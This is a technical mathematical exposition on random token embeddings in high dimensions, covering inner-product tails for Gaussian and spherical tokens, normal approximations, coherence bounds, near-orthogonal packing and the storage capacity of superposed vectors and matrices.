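We can compute this function for the inner product in two steps. For a fixed x, the inner product is normal with variance ‖x‖², and the mean of exp(s⟨x, y⟩) over y is exp(s²‖x‖²/2). The probability density of x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2). Multiplying the two leaves exp(−(1 − s²)‖x‖²/2), and integrating over x gives

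E[exp(s⟨x, y⟩)] = (1 − s²)^(−d/2), for |s| < 1.

At s = 1 the growth of the exponential exactly cancels the decay of the density, so arbitrarily long tokens contribute as much as short ones and the mean is infinite. It is also infinite for every larger |s|. Liu and Rácz derive the same formula one coordinate at a time, by showing that the mean of exp(sXY) for two standard normal variables is 1/√(1 − s²).

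The factor 1/√(1 − s²) is at most exp(s²) when s² ≤ 1/2, so the moment generating function is at most exp(ds²). Choosing the best s in this range for each t bounds the probability of an inner product above t by exp(−t²/(4d)) up to t = √2·d, and by exp(−t/(2√2)) beyond. The constant 1/(2√2) is not the best possible, since the true decay is close to exp(−t) for very large t. No sub-Gaussian bound can hold for all t, because a sub-Gaussian variable has a finite moment generating function for every s, and this one is infinite when |s| ≥ 1. The tail is exponential because once the two tokens point the same way, the inner product can grow only if they get longer. Each then needs a squared length of about t, and the joint density of such a pair is proportional to exp(−t).

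For two tokens on the unit sphere, Liu and Rácz prove that the absolute inner product is at least t/√d with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/4), for t ≥ 1 and d ≥ 2. They start from the Beta law of the squared cosine and get an exponent of −(d − 1)t²/(2d). Their last step replaces (d − 1)/(2d) with its minimum, 1/4, reached at d = 2, which makes the bound much looser in high dimensions. At d = 768 and t = 6, the final bound is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, while the expression just before it gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, close to the exact 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

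They conclude correctly that inner products concentrate better on the sphere than in Gaussian space, but their two bounds do not show this for the inner products possible on the sphere. If we measure the Gaussian inner product in units of √d and allow either sign, its bound is also 2 exp(−t²/4) up to t = √(2d), which is 39 at d = 768. Spherical tokens cannot go beyond t = √d, which is 27.7. The two bounds therefore coincide over the sphere's whole range, although the table shows that the exact probabilities differ.

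A Gaussian token's projection onto any fixed direction is exactly normal, so the token itself is not heavy-tailed. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) classes both Gaussian and spherical vectors as sub-Gaussian, with a constant that stays bounded as d grows. One-hot vectors scaled to length √d meet the definition only formally, because their constant grows as √d. The Gaussian inner product has a slower-decaying tail only when both tokens are random, because only then can both be unusually long.

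### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound shows that large cosines are rare, but leaves open whether they are even rarer. Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPPcc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, bound the probability on the sphere from both sides. Their subject is communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something from their combined inputs, and they use random points on a sphere as the inputs. For every δ between 0 and 1 they prove that

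¼ (1 − δ²)^(d−1) ≤ P(|cosine| ≥ δ) ≤ (1/δ)(1 + δ²)^(−(d−1)/2).

The proof replaces a spherical token with a normalised Gaussian one. The cosine then has the distribution of G/√(G² + V²), where G is one normal coordinate and V is the length of the vector formed by the other d − 1. Its absolute value is at least δ exactly when (1 − δ²)G² ≥ δ²V². Because G and V are independent, the mean of the exponential of (1 − δ²)G² − δ²V² splits into simple factors, which give the upper bound. For the lower bound, the proof holds V fixed, bounds the normal tail of G from below and then averages over V.

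Both bounds shrink exponentially in d for a fixed δ, so the exact value does too. But at d = 768 and δ = 0.5, the bounds are about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷, while the exact value is 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰. They are useful for proofs that need only some exponential rate, but too loose for estimating how many close pairs to expect.

Bun and Juvekar also show that the absolute value of a cosine is at most δ with probability at most 2δ√d. At d = 768, the probability that a cosine is within 0.001 of zero is therefore at most about 5.5 percent (the exact figure is about 2.2 percent). Such small inner products complicate their argument because rounding the vectors to a grid can flip the sign.

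### Averages of exponentials

Events with a probability of 10⁻³⁹ will never occur in practice, so the tails make no difference for most purposes. They do matter for a mean of exponentials, because the exponential function can grow faster than the probability shrinks. Theorists often need such means because the softmax adds up exponentials of inner products.

Take the mean of exp(β⟨x, y⟩), where β is the inverse temperature. For Gaussian tokens this is the moment generating function at s = β. With β = 1 it is infinite in every dimension. With β = 1/√d it equals

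(1 − 1/d)^(−d/2),

which is 2 at d = 2, 1.69 at d = 10 and 1.6493 at d = 768, and tends to √e, or 1.6487. The limit is what we would expect, because ⟨x, y⟩/√d has variance 1 and is nearly normal, and the mean of exp(Z) for a standard normal Z is √e.

In the table, the spherical tokens lie on the sphere of radius √d so that the typical inner product at d = 768 is 27.7 for every type of pair. In the mixed pair, x is on that sphere and y is Gaussian.

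| Mean of | Sphere and sphere | Sphere and Gaussian | Gaussian and Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(⟨x, y⟩/√d) | 1.6482 | 1.6487 | 1.6493 |
| exp(⟨x, y⟩/2) | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 9 × 10⁴⁷ |
| exp(⟨x, y⟩) | 8 × 10¹²⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁶⁶ | infinite |

With β = 1/√d, using Gaussian tokens instead of tokens on the sphere changes the mean by less than 0.1 percent. With β = 1/2, it changes the mean by a factor of about 10¹⁰, and with β = 1, the mean is finite only for tokens on the sphere.

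The median of every quantity in the table is 1, because the inner product is as often positive as negative. In the lower two rows, the mean is far from the value for almost every pair. If we drew a million Gaussian pairs with β = 1, the largest inner product would be around 133, and its exponential would make up most of the sample average. A larger sample would tend to contain a larger maximum, so the average would never converge. Fixing the lengths makes the mean finite, but it still doesn't reflect typical pairs. The mean of 8 × 10¹²⁵ on the sphere comes from pairs with a cosine near 0.62, which have a probability below 10⁻⁸¹. For tokens of length √d, the mean reflects typical pairs only if β is small, of order 1/√d. On the unit sphere the inner products are already small, and the mean of exp(⟨x, y⟩) is about 1.0007.

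A proof about Gaussian tokens must therefore treat probabilities and means differently. Ignoring an event of probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ changes any probability by at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it can change a mean from infinite to finite. The mean of exp(⟨x, y⟩) is infinite only when we average over the lengths of both tokens. If x has a fixed length ℓ, the mean over y is exp(ℓ²/2).

Chen and colleagues use such a mixed pair in their lower bound on memory. One party encodes a string of bits by choosing which vectors from a shared Gaussian list to feed to the algorithm. The other party recovers a bit by querying with the corresponding vector, rescaled to length r/2. If that vector is in the data, its own term stands out, and the terms of the other vectors are noise. Because the query has a fixed length, each of the other inner products is exactly normal, with standard deviation (r/2)²/√d. Chen and colleagues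 can therefore expand the exponential in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution, so the variance of each noise term is just a sum of squared coefficients. Bun and Juvekar, whose vectors all lie on the sphere, use Gegenbauer polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the density of the cosine.

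## What the central limit theorem explains and what it does not

For most pairs of tokens, the rescaled inner product is nearly normal in both models. The central limit theorem explains this bell shape, though in these two models the shape can also be derived without it. The theorem does not explain the other properties of random tokens, such as their near-orthogonality and the rarity of close pairs.

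### Size, shape and tails

The inner product of two Gaussian tokens is the sum of d independent products x₁y₁, x₂y₂, …, each with mean 0 and variance 1. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms with the same distribution tends to their mean. The squares x₁², x₂², … have mean 1, so ‖x‖²/d → 1 and the lengths settle near √d. The products have mean 0, so ⟨x, y⟩/d → 0 and the cosine tends to zero. Near-orthogonality therefore follows from the law of large numbers alone, and the 1/√d rate follows from just adding the variances.

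The central limit theorem adds the shape of the distribution of ⟨x, y⟩. For any fixed v, the probability that ⟨x, y⟩ exceeds v√d tends, as d grows, to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds v, which is 2.3 percent for v = 2. The theorem does not give the error at a particular d, such as 768. A concentration inequality, such as exp(−t²/(4d)) for Gaussian pairs, holds at every d and for very rare events, but it gives only an upper bound on the probability.

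The central limit theorem applies directly to the inner product of Gaussian tokens, but it isn't needed. The inner product is exactly ‖x‖Z, where Z is standard normal, so dividing by √d gives Z times ‖x‖/√d. This factor is the only source of non-normality, and it tends to 1 by the law of large numbers. The central limit theorem is needed when the coordinates are not normal.

### The bell curve on the sphere

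The theorem does not apply directly to spherical tokens. The products x₁y₁, x₂y₂, … are uncorrelated but not independent, because the squared coordinates of each token must add up to 1. Sums of uncorrelated terms need not have a normal limit. *Counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem for triplewise independent random variables* constructs sums that have a different limit even though any three of their terms are independent. If both tokens are rotated so that x lies on the first axis, the inner product is the single coordinate y₁, and there is no sum for the theorem to apply to.

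The limit comes from the exact density instead. Let v = √d·t be the cosine in units of its standard deviation. Its density is proportional to (1 − v²/d)^((d−3)/2), and the logarithm of that expression is

((d − 3)/2) ln(1 − v²/d) = −v²/2 + 3v²/(2d) − v⁴/(4d) + smaller terms.

For a fixed v, the terms after −v²/2 vanish as d grows, leaving exp(−v²/2). At d = 768 and v = 1, the expression is 0.6075 and its limit is 0.6065. Spruill (2007), in *Asymptotic Distribution of Coordinates on High Dimensional Spheres*, uses Stirling's approximation to show that the constant in front tends to 1/√(2π). He then applies Scheffé's theorem, under which probabilities converge if their densities converge to a density.

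A shorter argument replaces the spherical token with a normalised Gaussian one. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, write √d·y₁ as Z₁ divided by the root mean square of Z₁, Z₂, …, where the Zs are d independent standard normal variables. The root mean square tends to 1 as d grows, by the law of large numbers, so the quotient tends to Z₁. This argument doesn't use the central limit theorem either.

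### Maxwell, Borel and the wrong name

The result is older than its usual names suggest. In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out that the velocities of gas particles follow the same law as errors of observation. *The ghosts of the Ecole Normale*, a history of the mathematician René Gateaux, describes how Émile Borel, who was also thinking about gases, reached the high-dimensional version in 1906. If the total kinetic energy is fixed, the velocity components of all the particles form a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and each component is one coordinate of that point. Borel proved that, as d grows, the share of a ball of radius R√d lying at height u tends to a normal density with standard deviation R. According to *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020), he found this independently of Maxwell.

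Many authors credit Henri Poincaré with the result. Spruill recounts that Diaconis and Freedman (1987), in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*, found no support for that attribution. The earliest reference they could find was Borel's. Later writers traced the result back to an analytical paper by Mehler in 1866. Johnson (2018), in *Entropy and a generalisation of "Poincare's Observation"*, explains that the attribution to Poincaré appears to be wrong, but Samani (2025), in *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random…*, still calls the result the Maxwell-Poincaré-Borel lemma.

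Gateaux found the same bell curve while trying to define averages over spaces of functions, which he approximated by balls of increasing dimension. He died in battle in October 1914, and his papers don't mention probability. Paul Lévy, who edited them, interpreted the result in terms of probability in 1922. Lévy also used the law of large numbers to explain why almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

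Borel asked a related question, whether all d coordinates of a single point, taken together, look like a sample from a normal distribution. They do, and Spruill shows that the fluctuations of their histogram around the normal curve shrink as 1/√d. Samani gives a bound with explicit constants. At d = 768, it guarantees with a probability of at least about 98 percent that the fraction of coordinates below any threshold is within 0.16 of the normal value. The bound is loose, since the largest gap is typically around 0.03.

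### How close to normal at 768 dimensions

Diaconis and Freedman also measured the error at finite d. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the first k coordinates of a token on the sphere of radius √d, compared with k independent standard normal variables, Diaconis and Freedman proved that this distance is at most

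(k + 3) / (d − k − 3).

For k = 1 and d = 768, the bound is 4/764, or 0.0052, so any probability involving one rescaled cosine is within about half a percentage point of its normal value. Johnson gives the same bound with an extra factor of 2 because some authors define total variation to be twice as large. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* contains a warning about this kind of mismatch, and anyone who combines bounds from different papers has to check for it.

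Dümbgen and colleagues reduce the bound to 0.0020, and to 0.0007 if the cosine is multiplied by √(d − 2) instead of √d. With √d, the true distance is about 0.35/d, or 0.0005 at d = 768, so even the original bound is only about eleven times too large.

For larger k, one random token is compared with k fixed tokens that are orthogonal to each other. At k = 64, the Diaconis-Freedman bound on the error is 0.096, and Dümbgen and colleagues give a bound of 0.044. At k = 384, the Diaconis-Freedman bound is above 1 and therefore useless. The approximation itself must fail at k = d, because the squares of the rescaled coordinates add up to exactly d and those of independent normal variables do not. The error vanishes only if k grows more slowly than d.

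A small total variation distance controls probabilities and averages of bounded quantities, but not averages of unbounded ones. Johnson therefore bounds the relative entropy, a stronger measure of difference, which extends the approximation to averages of quantities that grow no faster than the sum of the squared coordinates. This does not cover the exponentials in a softmax, which grow faster.

### Two models on opposite sides of the bell curve

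The fourth moment shows how each model approaches the normal curve. On the sphere, the mean of t⁴ given earlier makes the kurtosis 3d/(d + 2), which is 3 − 6/(d + 2). For Gaussian tokens, the product of two independent standard normal variables has a kurtosis of 3 × 3 = 9, an excess of 6 over the normal value. Summing d independent copies divides the excess by d. The excess kurtosis is thus

- −6/(d + 2) for two spherical tokens;
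- +6/d for two Gaussian tokens.

At d = 768 both are smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, so the difference is easier to see in low dimensions. At d = 10, the inner product is more than two standard deviations from zero for 3.7 percent of spherical pairs and 5.0 percent of Gaussian pairs, compared with 4.6 percent for a normal distribution.

The leading correction to the whole density has the same symmetry. To order 1/d, the normal density has to be multiplied by

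1 ∓ (v⁴ − 6v² + 3)/(4d),

with the minus sign for spherical tokens and the plus sign for Gaussian ones. Compared with the normal curve, the spherical density is lower in the centre, higher between 0.74 and 2.33 standard deviations and lower again beyond. The Gaussian density departs from the curve in the opposite direction at each of these points.

Both errors shrink as 1/d, faster than the 1/√d rate guaranteed by the Berry–Esseen bound, the standard error bound for the central limit theorem. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Xu, 2022) gives the bound on the error in a tail probability as ρ/√d, where ρ is the mean absolute cube of one standardised term. For a product of two standard normal variables, ρ is 8/π, so the bound at d = 768 is 0.092. The actual error for Gaussian tokens is at most about 0.0002, because the terms are symmetric and have a continuous distribution.

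A better general rate is impossible. If every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the inner product is a whole number, and at d = 768 it is exactly 0 for 2.9 percent of pairs. The cumulative distribution therefore jumps by 2.9 percentage points at 0. Because the normal distribution is continuous, its error near 0 must be at least half that jump, or 1.4 percentage points.

### One rare event, four calculations

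The table gives the probability that two random spherical tokens in 768 dimensions have a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2, which is 5.5 standard deviations from zero. For Gaussian tokens, it gives the probability that the inner product is beyond the same number of standard deviations from zero, which corresponds to ±0.2d, or ±153.6.

| Method | Two spherical tokens | Two Gaussian tokens |
|---|---|---|
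| Exact law | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Normal approximation | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Exponential inequality | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Normal approximation plus its guaranteed error | 0.0052 | 0.18 |

The exact law for spherical tokens gives one pair in 45 million. The normal approximation is a third too high for spherical tokens and about a quarter too low for Gaussian tokens. The upper bound for spherical tokens is 2 exp(−dc²/2) with c = 0.2, and the upper bound for Gaussian tokens comes from their moment generating function. Both bounds are valid, but they are more than ten times too high.

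The last row shows the most that a limit theorem with an additive error can guarantee. The Diaconis-Freedman bound allows the true probability to be anywhere from 0 to 0.0052, and that upper limit is over 200,000 times the exact value. The Berry-Esseen bound is worse. Xu makes the same point in general terms, noting that the tail probability is exponentially small while the approximation error is only of order 1/√d. A paper that cites the central limit theorem and then multiplies a normal tail probability by the number of token pairs has not justified its result, even if the result is roughly right. GPT-2's vocabulary has 1.26 billion pairs, so an event with a probability near 10⁻⁸ still matters.

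The central limit theorem does not justify the normal approximation at a fixed nonzero cosine c, even when the dimension d is large. Such a cosine is c√d standard deviations from zero, so it moves further into the tail as d grows, whereas the theorem covers a fixed number of standard deviations. Substituting v = c√d into the term −v⁴/(4d) gives −c⁴d/4, whose magnitude grows with d. For a cosine of 0.2, the normal approximation is too high by a factor of 1.34 at d = 768 and 5.3 at d = 4,096. For a cosine of 0.5 at d = 768, the factor is about 1.7 million. As a rule of thumb, the approximation gives accurate ratios only for cosines well below d^(−1/4), which is 0.19 at d = 768.

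For spherical tokens, bounding the ratio of the exact probability to the normal one is more useful than bounding their difference. Dümbgen and colleagues prove that any event involving one rescaled cosine is at most (1 − 3/d)^(−1/2) times as probable as under the standard normal distribution, however rare the event is. At d = 768 this factor is 1.002, so the normal tail probability increased by 0.2 percent is an upper bound on the sphere, though it may be far too high. The inequality in the table follows because a standard normal variable exceeds v in absolute value with probability at most exp(−v²/2) and the factor is at most 2 for every d ≥ 4.

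Nothing similar holds for two Gaussian tokens, because the ratio of their exponential tail to the normal one grows without limit.

### Which other coordinates give a bell curve

The central limit theorem matters most for tokens that are neither Gaussian nor spherical. If all coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each product xᵢyᵢ also has mean 0 and variance 1. The rescaled inner product then has a normal limit whatever the distribution of the coordinates, a property called universality.

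Tokens whose coordinates are random signs are the simplest case. Each has length exactly √d, and the inner product of two tokens is a sum of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, found in textbooks such as *HDP 2*, bounds the probability that their cosine falls outside ±c by 2 exp(−dc²/2), the same expression as on the sphere. At d = 768 and c = 0.2, the exact probability is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, close to the values for the other two models.

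In the spherical and Gaussian models, the inner product of a random token y with any fixed token x is close to normal in high dimensions. If y has random signs instead, this holds only when the length of x is spread over many coordinates. For example, if x is one-hot, the inner product is one of y's signs, so it takes two equally likely values however many dimensions there are.

Universality also applies more to the inner product than to the individual coordinates. Spruill considers points whose absolute coordinates, rather than their squares, have a fixed sum. Each coordinate then approaches a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a normal curve. The inner product of two such tokens is still close to normal because it sums many terms of finite variance.

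The limit fails when the coordinates have heavy enough tails. *HDP 2* lists the exponential, Poisson, Cauchy and Pareto distributions among those that are not sub-Gaussian. The central limit theorem still holds for centred exponential and Poisson coordinates because their variance is finite, and only the tail bounds get weaker. Cauchy coordinates have infinite variance, and a handful of them make up most of a token's squared length. The root mean square of the cosine is still exactly 1/√d, by symmetry, but most cosines are much smaller and a few are very large. A cosine is large when the largest coordinates of both tokens fall in the same position, which has a probability of order 1/d. At d = 768, roughly one pair of Cauchy tokens in 200 has a cosine beyond ±0.2, compared with one pair in 45 million on the sphere.

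A few dominant coordinates can also make the normal approximation poor, even without heavy tails. Suppose one of a Gaussian token's 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate contributes 12 percent of the mean squared length (100 of 867) but 93 percent of the variance of the inner product (10,000 of 10,767), because the variance of a product of two coordinates is the product of their variances. The inner product's excess kurtosis is 5.2, close to the value of 6 for a single product, so the inner product behaves as if the tokens had little more than one dimension. It would take about 67,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 to bring the excess kurtosis below 0.1.

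## Many tokens at once: largest overlaps and accumulated interference

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains about 1.25 billion pairs, enough that some have overlaps that would be very unlikely for a single random pair. Small overlaps also add up when a model combines many tokens in one vector. We can calculate the size of both effects from the distribution of a single pair's overlap, but not how the overlaps of different pairs depend on each other.

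### The union bound and two scales

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent, so the bound is the usual tool for extending a result from one pair of tokens to many.

For two spherical tokens, the cosine exceeds c with probability at most exp(−dc²/2). Compare one fixed token with n random ones. The probability that any of them has a cosine above c is at most n exp(−dc²/2), which drops below 1 once c exceeds

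√(2 ln n / d).

This is the scale of the cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour. For the coherence, the largest absolute cosine in the whole collection, there are about n²/2 pairs and two signs, so the bound is n² exp(−dc²/2). It drops below 1 once c exceeds

2√(ln n / d).

The coherence scale is √2 times the nearest-neighbour scale, because squaring the number of inner products compared doubles its logarithm, and the scale grows as the square root of that logarithm. Dimension matters far more than the number of tokens. Quadrupling the dimension halves both scales, while going from 50,000 tokens to 2.5 billion raises them by only 41 percent.

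The union bound gives only an upper bound on the probability that a collection contains a close pair. If close pairs came in clumps, most collections would contain none, and the coherence would usually be much smaller than the bound suggests. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) rules this out by showing that any two of the cosines are independent, even if they share a token. Once x is fixed, its cosines with y and z depend on separate random draws, and their distribution is the same for every x. The number of pairs beyond c is then close to a Poisson variable, so the probability that there are none is close to exp(−m), where m is the expected number of such pairs. The table applies this to 50,000 tokens.

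| n = 50,000 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine of one pair | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbour of a fixed token, √(2 ln n/d) | 0.17 | 0.073 |
| Nearest neighbour, median from the exact law | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Coherence, 2√(ln n/d) | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Coherence, median from the exact law | 0.22 | 0.097 |

The simple formulas give slightly high values because they use an upper bound on the tail. At d = 768, about 2 percent of random vocabularies of this size have a coherence above 0.24. All these values also hold for Gaussian tokens.

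### When ln n is comparable to d

For 50,000 tokens in 32 dimensions, 2√(ln n/d) gives 1.16, which no cosine can reach. The formula fails because exp(−dc²/2) is a poor substitute for the true tail at large c. The tail shrinks roughly as (1 − c²)^(d/2), and setting n²(1 − c²)^(d/2) equal to 1 gives

c = √(1 − n^(−4/d)).

In 32 dimensions this is 0.86. Cai and Jiang prove the corresponding limit, in which the coherence tends to √(1 − e^(−4β)) if (ln n)/d tends to a constant β, to 0 if ln n grows more slowly than d, and to 1 if ln n grows faster.

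Statisticians encounter this regime when they measure many variables on few subjects, because a correlation is also a cosine. Cai and colleagues calculate that with 50 unrelated variables and 30 observations of each, the largest correlation can reach 0.615 by chance. Language models are far from this regime. At d = 768 and n = 50,000, the correction changes the coherence estimate from 0.237 to 0.234. At that dimension, a random collection would need more than 10²⁴ tokens before a cosine of 0.5 became likely.

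### The best possible arrangement

A designer who places the vectors deliberately can do much better than chance, but only up to a limit. The Welch bound, which Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, use as their starting point, states that any n unit vectors in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

The proof uses the n × n table of all inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d, so it is at least n²/d. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared inner products. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives a lower bound on the average squared cosine, and the largest squared cosine is at least the average.

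For 50,000 vectors, the Welch bound on coherence is 0.036 at d = 768 and 0.015 at d = 4,096. Random tokens have a coherence about six times larger in both cases, but only because a few pairs overlap unusually strongly. Their mean squared cosine is 1/d, only 1.6 percent above the Welch minimum at d = 768.

A set attains the bound only if all its pairs have the same absolute cosine and its vectors cover all directions evenly (*Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames*, 2026). Such a set of real vectors can have at most d(d + 1)/2 members, or 295,296 at d = 768 (*On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames*, 2016). Larger sets have a coherence of at least 1/√d, the orthoplex bound, and sets with more than (d + 2)(d − 1) members, or 590,590 at d = 768, have a strictly higher coherence. The orthoplex bound equals the typical cosine of a single random pair,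 so in a set that attains it, even the closest pair is no closer than a typical pair of random tokens.

*The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) describes maximal sets of mutually unbiased bases as arrangements that reach the orthoplex bound. These are orthonormal bases in which any two vectors from different bases have an absolute cosine of 1/√d. In real spaces, d/2 + 1 such bases exist whenever d is a power of 4. For d = 4,096, this gives 8.4 million vectors with a coherence of 1/64, or 0.0156. The coherence of any 50,000 of these vectors is within 5 percent of the Welch bound.

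### How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit

A popular slogan says that a space of d dimensions holds exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors. This is true as d grows, but the exponent can be small. Suppose we accept cosines between −ε and ε. The union bound guarantees a positive chance of success for random drawing as long as n² exp(−dε²/2) is below 1, so as long as n is below

exp(dε²/4).

With ε = 0.1, the guarantee exp(dε²/4) gives about 7 vectors at d = 768 and about 28,000 at d = 4,096. Under the exact law, the chance of success is still even at about 16 and 99,000 vectors, respectively. At d = 768, random drawing does far worse than an orthonormal basis, which has 768 vectors with no overlap. The guarantee exceeds the size of the basis only above about 3,200 dimensions.

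Choosing the vectors one at a time, each to fit those already chosen, guarantees more of them than drawing them all at random. If a random vector's inner product with a given vector falls outside the tolerance with probability p, each chosen vector rules out a share p of the sphere, so there is room for at least 1/p vectors. That gives 7 billion vectors at d = 4,096 but only 181 at d = 768, fewer than the 768 in an orthogonal basis. At this tolerance, the slogan describes the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 much better than the smallest GPT-2. With ε = 1/3, random drawing alone guarantees 1.8 billion vectors at d = 768.

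Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, asks how many such vectors fit at the dimensions that language models use. Luisto claims no new theorems, and the general bounds collected in the survey are of little use at d = 768. One bound comes from the area of the sphere, since each vector and its opposite occupy a cap and the caps must not overlap. It allows up to 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ vectors at a tolerance of 0.1, and up to 6.8 × 10¹¹⁶ at a tolerance of 0, where the true maximum is 768.

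Luisto gets a much smaller count from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a set of points can be mapped to a lower dimension with little change in the distances between them. At a tolerance of 1/3, this gives 13 vectors, or only 6 if we convert distances to cosines exactly. The lemma is weak here because it has to preserve distances within any set of points. The union bound only has to cover overlaps between random vectors, and it gives 1.8 billion.

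Luisto then tested three methods in simulation. The first draws twice as many random vectors as needed and discards half. The second projects an orthonormal basis from a higher dimension and also discards some of the vectors. The third treats the vectors and their opposites as particles that repel each other, and moves them apart step by step. The table compares the lowest coherence found at d = 768 with the median for plain random drawing and the Welch bound.

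| Vectors | Plain random drawing | Luisto's best | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.19 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.034 |

In these runs, simple optimisation easily beats chance, and at a tolerance of 0.1 it fits over ten times as many vectors as a basis contains. Mutually unbiased bases show that the limit is not close to these results, although Luisto suggests that agreement between different methods might be weak evidence that it is. In 256 dimensions, these bases give 33,024 vectors with a coherence of 1/16, or 0.0625, while Luisto's best result there for 8,000 vectors is 0.160. Three perpendicular copies of this arrangement fit into 768 dimensions, giving 99,072 vectors with the same coherence, which is lower than the simulations reached with 5,000.

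### What comes back from a sum

Suppose a model stores n spherical tokens by adding them up, m = x₁ + … + xₙ, and later tests whether x₁ is among them by taking the inner product

⟨m, x₁⟩ = 1 + ⟨x₂, x₁⟩ + … + ⟨xₙ, x₁⟩.

The signal is 1. Each of the other n − 1 terms has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and they are independent once x₁ is fixed, so their sum is noise with standard deviation √((n − 1)/d), or nearly √(n/d). At d = 768, the noise is about 0.36 for 100 stored tokens and about 1, the size of the signal, for 768 tokens. For Gaussian tokens, the signal is near d and the noise is near √(nd), so the ratio of noise to signal is still about √(n/d).

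Searching the whole vocabulary requires a wider margin, because the largest response among 50,000 tokens absent from the sum is about √(2 ln 50,000), or 4.7, standard deviations. This response stays below a threshold of one half only if n is below d/(8 ln 50,000), which is about 9 tokens at d = 768 and 47 at d = 4,096.

A guarantee based on coherence alone is stricter. Cai and Jiang cite a condition from compressed sensing, the recovery of signals with few nonzero components from a small number of measurements. If a collection of vectors has coherence μ, any combination of k of them can be recovered exactly whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. At the median coherence of 50,000 random tokens, this guarantees recovery of combinations of up to 2 tokens at d = 768 and up to 5 at d = 4,096. The condition covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up and interference grows in proportion to k. Random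 overlaps mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √k.

A matrix stores far more than a vector. To associate each input token xⱼ with an output token uⱼ, a model can add up the n matrices uⱼxⱼᵀ, whose entries are the products of the coordinates of uⱼ and xⱼ. Multiplying the sum by xᵢ and taking the inner product with uᵢ gives

1 + the sum of ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩⟨xⱼ, xᵢ⟩ over all j other than i.

Each term is now a product of two small cosines, with variance 1/d², so the noise is about √n/d. For 50,000 associations at d = 768, the noise is 0.29, compared with 8.1 for a plain sum of 50,000 tokens. The number of associations can therefore grow roughly as d², the number of entries in the matrix, rather than as d.

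### Storage capacity after training

This calculation assumes a hand-built matrix. Vural and colleagues study when gradient descent finds it. Their one-layer transformer reads sequences of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V. One token in each sequence carries a marker, and the model must find that token and return its label. The embeddings are random, and they train the model with three gradient steps on N sequences.

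For the version with attention only, they prove that accuracy tends to 1 if, up to logarithmic factors,

d² ≥ V and N d^(3/2) ≥ √V L².

The condition d² ≥ V describes the capacity of the matrix. The other condition concerns learning and arises because the average token vector in the data is not zero, which adds a bias to the gradient that can drown out the marker. Sample size and dimension multiply in this condition, so more of one compensates for less of the other. Doubling the sequence length requires four times as many samples or about 2.5 times as many dimensions. If N is close to V, the smallest size at which every token appears in the data, the model still reaches full capacity for sequences up to about V^(5/8) tokens long. Longer sequences require more dimensions or more data. Adding a layer of width m changes the capacity condition to md ≥ V, which permits a smaller d.

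Their experiments come close to these exponents. For sequences about as long as the vocabulary, the required d² grew as V^2.02 with N near V log V (predicted exponent 2) and as V^1.42 with N near V^1.5 (predicted exponent about 1.3). When they trained with the Adam optimiser for 16 passes over the data, the required dimension fell to nearly the capacity limit, so the exact exponents apply to early training. Some of the trade-off is unavoidable. Any method that receives only noisy versions of the untrained model's attention outputs, and of the products of their coordinates, fails if N is below about V times the smaller of 1 and L/d².

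### Predictable one at a time, but not together

The results so far used the distribution of a single cosine and independence between pairs of cosines or among all cosines with one fixed token. The whole table of inner products cannot be treated as independent normal noise, because the three inner products among any three tokens are dependent.

Take three spherical tokens and call their cosines a, b and c. Their joint density is proportional to

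(1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc)^((d−4)/2).

Without the term 2abc, the density for large d would be close to a product of three separate bell curves. That term makes combinations with a positive product slightly more likely. If x has a positive cosine with y, and y has one with z, then the cosine between x and z tends to be slightly positive too. Given a and b, the mean of c is ab. For two typical cosines at d = 768 this is 0.0013, or 3.6 percent of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect in a single triangle.

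But n tokens form about n³/6 triangles. Multiply every cosine by √d so that it has variance 1. The product of the three cosines in a triangle then has mean 1/√d and a standard deviation near 1. Added over all triangles, the signal is n³/(6√d) and the noise about √(n³/6), so the ratio of signal to noise is

√(n³ / (6d)).

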